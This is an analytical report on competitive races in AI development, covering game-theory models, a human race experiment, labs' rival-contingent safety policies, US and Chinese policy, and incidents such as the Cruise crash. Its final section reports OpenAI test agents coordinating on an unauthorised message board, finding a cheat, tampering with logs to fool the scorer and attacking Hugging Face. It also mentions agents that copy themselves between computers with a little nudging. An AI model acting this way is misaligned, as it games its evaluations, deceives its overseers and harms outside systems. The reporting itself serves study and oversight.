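Lower enmity makes this race safer. So does a higher *µ*, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners. More teams usually make it more dangerous. If two teams have an enmity of 1, a maximum skill of 2 and no idea how skilled anyone is, including themselves, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero. With five teams the risk is 60 percent, because each team has only one chance in five of winning and so gives up less by taking risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier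 AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can. Suppose the first AGI deployed has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each of two countries loses 1,000. A country that deploys first has an expected loss of 100 from the catastrophe, but it also has a chance at the prize. A country that waits while its rival deploys has the same expected loss and gets nothing. Because this loss is the same either way, it doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational countries deploy at an expected loss.

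The argument holds only if the rival deploys anyway. If one country's restraint led the other to hold back too, the country that waited would avoid the loss of 100. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose work Tan discusses, found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because they model countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas his countries are already in one.

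*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, and its results are more hopeful. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing can't last, and a firm that is ahead pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

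Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and moving only as fast as safety research would raise them by 5 percent. Racing then adds 5 percentage points a year, so both firms do better at the slower pace if racing brings a yearly risk of more than about 5 percent of a disaster that wipes out their profits. This calculation counts only the firms' own losses, so it holds even if they care about no one else.

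Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mostly about what a developer that slows down has left to protect. In Tan's model, the winner takes nearly everything, so the loser might as well gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep earning while they pause, and each can see whether the other has paused. A two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) supports this reading, since a mutual pause is stable in more cases when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build the technology also helps stabilize a pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race, so the country can't take their speed as given.

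Tan proposes two remedies. The developer alone would be liable for the full harm to both countries, and the winner's prize would be shared by agreement. He doubts that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", would slow the race, because they leave the prize intact. But some disasters may shrink the prize. Chernobyl probably helped keep Western reactor orders from recovering, which left reactor makers with less to race for. An AI accident that made governments or customers refuse the technology could do the same, although a country seeking military power might not care what customers thought.

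### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. In the two-team example, the disaster risk is zero when nobody knows anyone's skill, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when each team knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay in front.

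This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model. They call a race more decisive when a small lead gives a bigger chance of winning. A state ahead by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, about 65 percent at 6, and nearly always at 60. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the example they plot, open information is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

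The argument is that open information leads rivals to relax if they discover they are far apart, and to cut corners if they discover they are close. When luck matters a good deal, cutting corners gains them little, so the relaxing effect is larger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check and feared that it was far behind, so it built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet satellite Sputnik was a public demonstration, which is supposed to slow a race, but it sped up the American space programme because it came from a close rival. There is only one case for each combination of secrecy and closeness, so these examples illustrate the model but hardly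 test it.

Fudenberg and Koh favor openness more firmly. If firms can hide their newest models for a while, each can build up a lead before its rival can respond, which makes it harder to agree to go slowly. They disagree with Armstrong and colleagues less than it seems, because the two models make different assumptions. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other, so they can use information only to decide how hard to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms watch each other continuously, so a firm that slows down can expect its rival to notice.

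Trust matters as well as openness. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops racing cannot restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and somewhat better monitoring can make things worse because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

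Testing also produces information that a developer may not want its rivals to have. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that an unreleased model had found serious security flaws in widely used software. The warning helped others fix the flaws, but it also showed competitors what the model could do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can publish proof of a danger, knowing that a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up. Developers with a valuable lead have the most to lose, so they keep quiet more often.

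In Ding's model, paying a developer to publish warnings can make its rival speed up more often. Over a range of payments, doubling the developer's total benefit from a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Warnings still reduce the overall risk if the developer publishes them only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, but warnings published for an outside reward may not.

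### Falling behind, and making the technology safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with open information, a close race is the most dangerous. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a close race can be safer. In their model, two states gain knowledge over time, and in each period they can wait or deploy. They can also choose a weaker version of the technology that they understand better. A disaster is worse for each state than losing the race.

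A state that is hopelessly behind waits, because cutting corners would hardly help it. A state that is closer behind also waits if enmity is only moderate. But a capable state that trails a bitter enemy deploys too early, because a gamble is its best chance of winning. Once it catches up, it can be more careful. Armstrong's model can't produce this result, because when all teams know each other's skill, the most skilled one always wins and only its safety level matters.

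Stafford and colleagues found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, two states have low enmity and one is ahead, and each use of the most powerful version it can build carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything until the one behind catches up. If researchers cut it to 16 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. Further safety improvements bring the overall risk down again.

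Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research always favours restraint. In their model, better safety research lets firms advance faster without any risk, so they lose less by going slowly. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it makes a reckless choice less dangerous and so more tempting. Whether safety research helps in practice could depend on which of these it mostly does.

### When rules improve a race

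*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a regulator should force developers to be careful. In its model, unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. The setback falls on the developer that took the risk, which is the arrangement that most encourages caution.

If the prize is close, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 at a speed of 1.5. Above that threshold, an individual developer can still gain by being unsafe, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe behaviour spreads on its own only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 at the same speed.

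Rules help when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers are careful anyway, and below it, rules only slow progress that developers would be better off making quickly. With more than two developers, the upper limit rises, so rules help in more cases. If the prize is far off, everyday profits matter more than winning and developers are often more careful than is good for them as a group, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take risks.

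Social welfare here means the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to customers and bystanders. The 33 percent figure is therefore far too high as a guide to when rules are worthwhile. The gap between the two thresholds is more informative because it shows that competition can keep a developer careless at levels of risk that both developers would rather avoid, even when the careless one bears the whole loss.

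### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar race online in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units of money, and tied players split the prize.

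A winner who had always chosen Unsafe lost everything with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The same rule applied to players who tied.

Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 27 each in the 60 percent version and about 7 in the 90 percent version. Yet in their main planned comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the two versions in how often people chose Unsafe. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

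The rival's last move was a better predictor of players' choices. When the two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the models in which carelessness spreads because each side responds to the other.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among pairs who had both just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead. But this result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing,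 so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on them.

The experiment also can't show how much carelessness competition causes, because every participant had a rival. A version in which people developed the technology alone would be a useful comparison. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody could lose through a rival's accident or gain customers from it. The experiment therefore doesn't test how people respond to the fear that an accident will hand the lead to someone else.

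*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same game played by frontier language models, in races between two or more companies. The models' strategies were more extreme than the human participants' and varied less.

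## What AI companies and governments say and do about this fear

In the online race experiment, players could be hurt only by their own carelessness, but AI companies and governments also have to worry about one another's accidents. They disagree about whether an accident or a delay is more likely to make a country lose its lead. Most of the people on either side run companies or governments that would gain if others believed them, so it helps to look at what each has given up as well as what they say.

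### The argument that an accident would lose the race

Janet Egan and Cole Salvador argued for caution in a Just Security article. Most Americans, they wrote, already feel more concerned than excited about AI. A large disaster, such as a major cyberattack or a pathogen designed with a model's help, would turn that concern into opposition. Politicians would respond with heavy rules that slowed American companies, and China could pass them. To prevent this, Egan and Salvador wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, to set up a central system for reporting AI incidents, and to agree with companies in advance on who does what in an emergency. They opposed blanket regulation.

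Egan and Salvador draw their evidence from nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported nuclear expansion in the early 1970s, and nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. They cite statistical work in which Three Mile Island is associated with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and they report that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl.

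These figures show that the industry shrank, but not that any country overtook another. Suppose one country starts 60 reactors a decade and another starts 40, and both cut back by 72 percent. They now start about 17 and 11, and the leader still has 60 percent of the total. Some of the 72 percent decline also can't be due to the accident, since construction starts had been falling since 1975.

Other parts of the nuclear record support Egan and Salvador more strongly. Fear of reactors did the most damage in democracies, and Russia took the export lead over several decades. An AI accident could likewise hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, because Americans can vote, sue and protest against data centres. But Chernobyl was a Soviet accident, so if the analogy holds, a disaster in China would also set American developers back, and testing in California could not prevent it. *China Is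 Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, opens with the flawed design and official bungling behind Chernobyl. That comparison is at least as much a warning for the American industry as for China.

The analogy between AI and nuclear technology may be a poor one. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue that it leads people into two mistakes. They treat both as disruptive technologies and overlook how differently the two work, and they imagine a new Cold War between two superpowers and forget everyone else. Su and Jia, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, are mainly interested in international regulation, but their complaint matters here too. A power company needs ten years and a building site to replace a reactor, whereas many users of an AI model could switch to a foreign one within days. Diversion could therefore be much faster than it has ever been with nuclear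 power, which would make the case for Egan and Salvador's conclusion stronger than their own evidence suggests.

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Guardian in February 2026 that AI risks a moment like the loss of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in New Jersey in 1937. Airships, he said, were "a dead technology from that point on", according to Futurism's *Blast Radius*. But no foreign airship maker took over Germany's passengers. Britain had given up on airships after its R101 crashed in 1930, the American navy had lost two large ones since, and aeroplanes were improving every year. In Wooldridge's example, then, one country's disaster damaged a whole industry that was already in trouble. That gives every AI developer a reason to prevent accidents anywhere, but it doesn't show that a country's own caution will keep it ahead.

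People on both sides of the Pacific now use the phrase "Chernobyl moment" about AI. *The Chernobyl Moment for Artificial Intelligence*, by the Canadian writer Charlie Angus, attributes the worry to Chinese researchers, one of whom compared AI development to driving ever faster on a narrowing road in thickening fog. The best-known use of the phrase was by Stephen Casper of MIT, at a conference in Beijing. Will Knight, who reported on the conference for WIRED, heard Chinese researchers worry about more ordinary disasters, such as AI trading systems setting off a financial crash. A professor at Fudan University in Shanghai showed him agents that will copy themselves from one computer to another with a little nudging.

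Knight came to think that Chinese developers care about safety mainly because an agent that misbehaves is a bad product. That ordinary commercial motive applies even if accidents never shift the lead from one country to another. He also found the Chinese less inclined to think that one country can succeed only if the other fails.

### The argument that delay would lose it

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

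In his speech, Vance did not estimate how much delay safety rules would cause, or how much an accident would cause. His argument depends on the rules causing more delay than an accident, and the small model of testing time does not establish that they would.

American policy since then has been more cautious than the speech. The government kept the AI Safety Institute, which Egan and Salvador had feared it would close, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre went on testing models. A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, also called for federal plans to respond to AI incidents. These measures were part of what advocates of caution wanted.

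President Trump postponed his 2026 executive order on testing new AI models, reportedly out of concern for America's lead over China. Under the order he issued in June, the government asks companies for access to their top models up to 30 days before release, though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. Also in June, officials with a specific danger in mind were willing to set back a leading American developer, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

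Chinese officials rarely say in public that safety has to wait. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, on the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' website) gives development and security equal weight. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang described safety as a condition for speed, saying that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

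China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put more weight on development in a September 2026 essay. He called AI the main arena of global technological competition, described innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement", and wrote that those who seize the opportunities in industries like AI will "grasp the pulse of the times" (Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a translation). In April he had written in the Communist Party's main theory journal that military AI was becoming a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

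Chen seems to fear that being behind in AI would leave China dependent on other countries. He warned that countries with an advantage in AI may cite national security to impose controls on technology, monopolise industry standards and build closed systems (Sizov, 2026, *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*). Premier Li Qiang had made a similar point at a conference in July 2025, saying that monopolies and blockades would make AI "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises" (SpaceWar). At the same conference a year later, President Xi Jinping asked how everyone could benefit from AI "when the divide keeps widening" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also warned of "new historical injustices" (Ma, 2026, South China Morning Post).

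Chinese companies have acted on the fear of dependence. When Knight visited in June 2026, Huawei showed him a system that links large numbers of its weaker chips by optical fibre. It nearly matches the performance of Nvidia's hardware but uses more power. Knight found that many people in China use it anyway, because they no longer trust Nvidia to be a reliable supplier. American export controls also limit their alternatives.

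The AI disasters that most worry Chen also differ from those in the American debate. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), he put deepfakes and influence campaigns that could destabilise society first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention human extinction. A government that mainly fears disorder will tightly control what its models can say, as China does, but still have strong reasons to push for more capable ones. The risk of its companies losing export sales after an accident would have little influence on either decision.

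There are plenty of cautious Chinese statements about AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects them, including a promise that people will be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI is an American institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, so it was looking for such statements. A less hopeful article from Tsinghua University's security centre (Tsinghua CISS, 2025) describes experts from many countries who agree at one conference after another that they share the same risks, then return to fierce competition as soon as the panels end.

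### The hope that a disaster will force a truce

Some people inside the industry appear to think an accident might help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for AI regulation, told NDTV in February 2026 that the head of one leading AI company had described a Chernobyl-scale disaster to him as the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". Russell explained in a podcast, quoted in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, that in the executive's other scenario governments stay out until something much bigger and perhaps irreversible happens.

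Russell believes that the chief executives of all the main AI companies want to "disarm" but can't do it alone. According to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, a company that stopped releasing models would lose its position to competitors, and its investors would remove whoever made the decision. American companies are on course to spend more than $600 billion on AI this year. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* adds that plans to go public could increase the pressure to build quickly.

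This is a second-hand account of one unnamed person's view, from a witness who has wanted regulation for years. The view is also convenient for the executive, since someone who thinks that only governments can stop the race has no need to stop. But it makes sense. No company can stop the race alone, but if a disaster led to rules that bound every company equally, they could all stop without any of them losing its place.

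This contradicts Egan and Salvador's argument that companies should prevent a disaster because the rules that follow would give China the lead. The executive is counting on those rules, and presumably on their applying to China too. As in the model of testing time, that expectation removes the competitive reason to prevent an accident.

The thalidomide disaster got an American drug law passed, but Senator Kefauver had drafted the bill for other reasons. An AI disaster might well bring regulation quickly, but probably through whatever bill was already in front of Congress, whether or not it dealt with the disaster's cause.

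### Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Each of the leading American AI developers publishes a policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will then require. Several of these policies let the developer depart from its commitments if a rival is careless.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's.

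Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company says they will protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but it promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, as Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that promises by one company made little sense while competitors kept advancing. The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying development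 if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

OpenAI's stated reason for its clause, like Anthropic's for its older one, is that releasing a model adds little danger when an equally dangerous one is already available, not that the company fears losing the lead. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 percent to 5 percent. A second one might raise it only to 5.5 percent, because most people who wanted such a model would already have it. With numbers like these, a company that holds back loses a lot and protects few people. But the clause also suits a company that is mainly worried about its market share, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

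OpenAI limits the damage by requiring that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. If every company followed this rule, each could lower its safeguards only to just above those of the least careful company. Google DeepMind's version has no such requirement.

A published clause could also make rivals more careful. A developer has less to gain from carelessness if it knows OpenAI will respond by relaxing its own safeguards. The same incentive sustains mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's race. It works only if the rival minds OpenAI relaxing, and a rival that is far behind may welcome the confusion. Players in the online experiment tended to respond to others' risks by taking risks themselves, and the clauses describe much the same behavior.

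Changing a policy document is easy, and none of these clauses proves that a company has released a model it would otherwise have held back. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders can at least check its clause. Anthropic's February condition is harder to check because its own leaders decide whether the company is ahead. In a close race, two companies could each conclude that the other is ahead, and neither would have to delay.

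### What Moonshot gave up

In October 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 of the 57.5 points it could have gained, or about a sixth.

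Moonshot's stated reason, which doesn't mention China's position in the race, was to limit misuse. There are other good explanations. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, which it did on November 4, and a developer can't withdraw or patch copies that people have already downloaded. Chen, the minister of state security, put cyberattacks second on his list of dangers in an essay published six weeks before the release, and a Chinese company has good reason to read what he writes. A model less useful to hackers is also easier to sell to cautious foreign customers.

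Moonshot kept its rank despite the sacrifice. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on an independent index, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The sacrifice may have been small, because few customers choose a model for its skill at breaking into computers. Skilled users may also be able to train the missing knowledge back in. Still, a developer in the country that is supposedly behind accepted a lower score on a test that its rivals also take, and nobody had forced it to do so openly.

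### The argument over pacing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

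The signatories asked governments to act because they didn't believe that one company or country could slow down alone. The letter itself didn't slow any company down. Many signatories presumably own shares in their employers, so a slower industry could cost them money, which makes their plea more believable than the same words from an executive. But a limit on pace that applied to everyone would also protect whichever of those employers are now ahead.

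Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei wanted a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require China's cooperation, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Beijing dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, as Thorbecke reported. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it considers AI a "core sovereignty capability".

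China's refusal is easy to understand, because a joint slowdown would have kept American companies in front. The developers who are ahead lose least from a joint pause, and they were the ones proposing it. But Chinese officials may still take the danger seriously. Around the same time, according to Thorbecke, China's regulators published a new version of their AI safety framework, in which they warned that AI development may start to accelerate itself. The employees who signed the July letter had a similar worry.

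On September 29, American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The government is to set minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by the end of January 2027.

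An auditor doesn't delay a release, so the accord commits the companies to little that would let a Chinese competitor catch up. Because all six took on the same obligations, none of them falls behind the others by meeting them. The companies may also hope that voluntary commitments will persuade Congress not to write stricter rules. The deadlines haven't passed yet, so the accord shows what the companies will agree to, but not whether they will do it.

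In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for laws that would burden developers more. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block risky training. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

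Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. If the wait stopped American developers for 60 to 90 days but not Chinese ones, the gap would shrink to a month or disappear. This is the worst case for Amodei's plan, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and their staff would keep working during the wait. Chinese developers also learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. Knight points out that American companies also distill one another's models, and that Moonshot's engineers have made real innovations of their own, so this effect is probably limited.

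David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that big companies were asking for rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Vance had warned about the same thing in Paris, saying governments should ask whom a safety rule benefits if a dominant company requests it. The suspicion is reasonable, because the American drug law of 1962 ended up protecting established companies.

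The details of Amodei's plan only partly support Sacks. Evaluators and risk assessments cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they burden the small one more. But the delay of 60 to 90 days would apply to much stronger models, which only a handful of companies, including Anthropic, can build. A company trying to shut out small competitors would have little reason to ask for that delay.

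Anthropic has adopted one of Amodei's proposals without waiting for a law. In October it gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Both companies can withhold some confidential information from publication. Neither has slowed down on its own, and Amodei had only offered to slow down together with everyone else. On November 9, two months after he first called for a slower pace, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks.

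## What AI failures since 2023 did to their makers and rivals

People who argue about which country would gain from an AI disaster mostly cite reactors and airships, but AI has had failures too. None has come close to Chernobyl. Two of them, and one forced withdrawal that wasn't an accident, are publicly documented well enough to ask whether the maker lost ground, whether a rival gained it, and whether the same thing would have happened anyway.

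### The Cruise accident

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit and dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just struck. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The DMV said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Within months Cruise had lost two co-founders, including its chief executive, and laid off almost a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

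Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had the most to gain. For much of 2023, it and Cruise were the only companies approved to give driverless rides in San Francisco (Teslarati, *Driverless ride-hailing increased significantly in San Francisco last year*, 2024). From 2024, Waymo was the only one that could charge for them anywhere in California (Our World in Data, *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis*, 2025). It gave about 81,100 paid rides in November 2023. In September 2026 it gave 1,528,823 in California alone, nearly nineteen times as many, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Across all its cities, Waymo reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch.

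Much of that growth would probably have come without the accident. The two companies together drove only 26,000 driverless miles in the first three months of 2023, while Waymo alone drove nearly a million between September and November, so it was already expanding fast when Cruise left the road. Waymo also couldn't have taken all of Cruise's riders, because in early 2024 it was still working through a waiting list in San Francisco. Its growth then depended on how fast it could add cars, not on whether it had a competitor. Waymo is no longer short of cars. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9 percent of its miles in California carried no rider, so a surviving Cruise would probably be taking business from it now.

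GM (2024) attributed its exit to the time and money it would need to expand and to an increasingly competitive market. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It didn't mention the accident, but a company has little reason to bring up an injury in a press release. Cruise had also carried no paying riders in California for over a year, while Waymo was gaining them. I'd guess the accident brought the decision forward, though GM could well have quit because of the expense a few years later anyway.

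The clearest gain for a foreign rival came in Dubai. In April 2021 the emirate's transport authority made Cruise its only provider of self-driving taxis until 2029 (James, 2021, *Dubai selects Cruise as exclusive provider of self-driving ride-hail services*). Cruise was to start in 2023 and run up to 4,000 cars by 2030. It was already behind schedule before anything went wrong in California, as it began testing in Dubai only in October 2023, with five cars and a safety driver in each. The project continued after the California suspension, and in December 2023 Cruise gave the crown prince a demonstration ride, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed goes on first test ride*.

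After GM pulled out, Dubai turned to Chinese companies. The National's *Self-driving taxis to hit Dubai roads this year under China tech partnership* (2025) reported a deal with the search company Baidu for 1,000 cars by 2028. Commercial service began in March 2026 with 100 cars from Baidu's Apollo Go and another Chinese company, WeRide, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA Launches Autonomous Taxi Services via Uber and Apollo Go*. Baidu doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

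WeRide launched a service with Uber in nearby Abu Dhabi in December 2024, the month GM quit, so Chinese operators were coming to the region regardless. But Cruise's contract would have kept them out of Dubai until 2029. They gained about three years there if Cruise could have delivered what it promised, though its slow start makes that doubtful.

The United States still kept its lead in robotaxis, at least by distance driven. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres) in California, while Baidu's service drove about 34 million kilometres across all its cities. The comparison is rough, because Baidu isn't the only Chinese operator and Waymo's total includes miles driven without passengers. Still, most of what Cruise lost at home went to another American company, much as Toshiba's talks with Turkey passed to Mitsubishi Heavy, another Japanese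 company.

The same regulator has since restricted Waymo. On November 11, 2026, the department barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone, and the company suspended freeway rides in every city (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). An earlier pause suggests that riders will come back. Waymo halted freeway trips for more than two months in the spring and summer, and its California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August. In September, after freeway trips resumed, they reached 357,000. Riders probably had few other robotaxis to switch to, though, so the recovery shows that the pause hadn't put them off but is weak evidence of what they would do if they had a choice.

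### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a standard set of exercises to test how well its agents could hack. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at OpenAI for six days and find out what had happened (METR, 2026).

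Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist and one of the three investigators. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it, partly by tampering with logs. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They did so to get a better score.

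OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's. On November 16 California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The suit could prove expensive, but it is less than a month old. The break-in may also have led OpenAI to let in outside assessors that November, but it is unlikely to be the only reason, since Anthropic had already admitted METR's staff.

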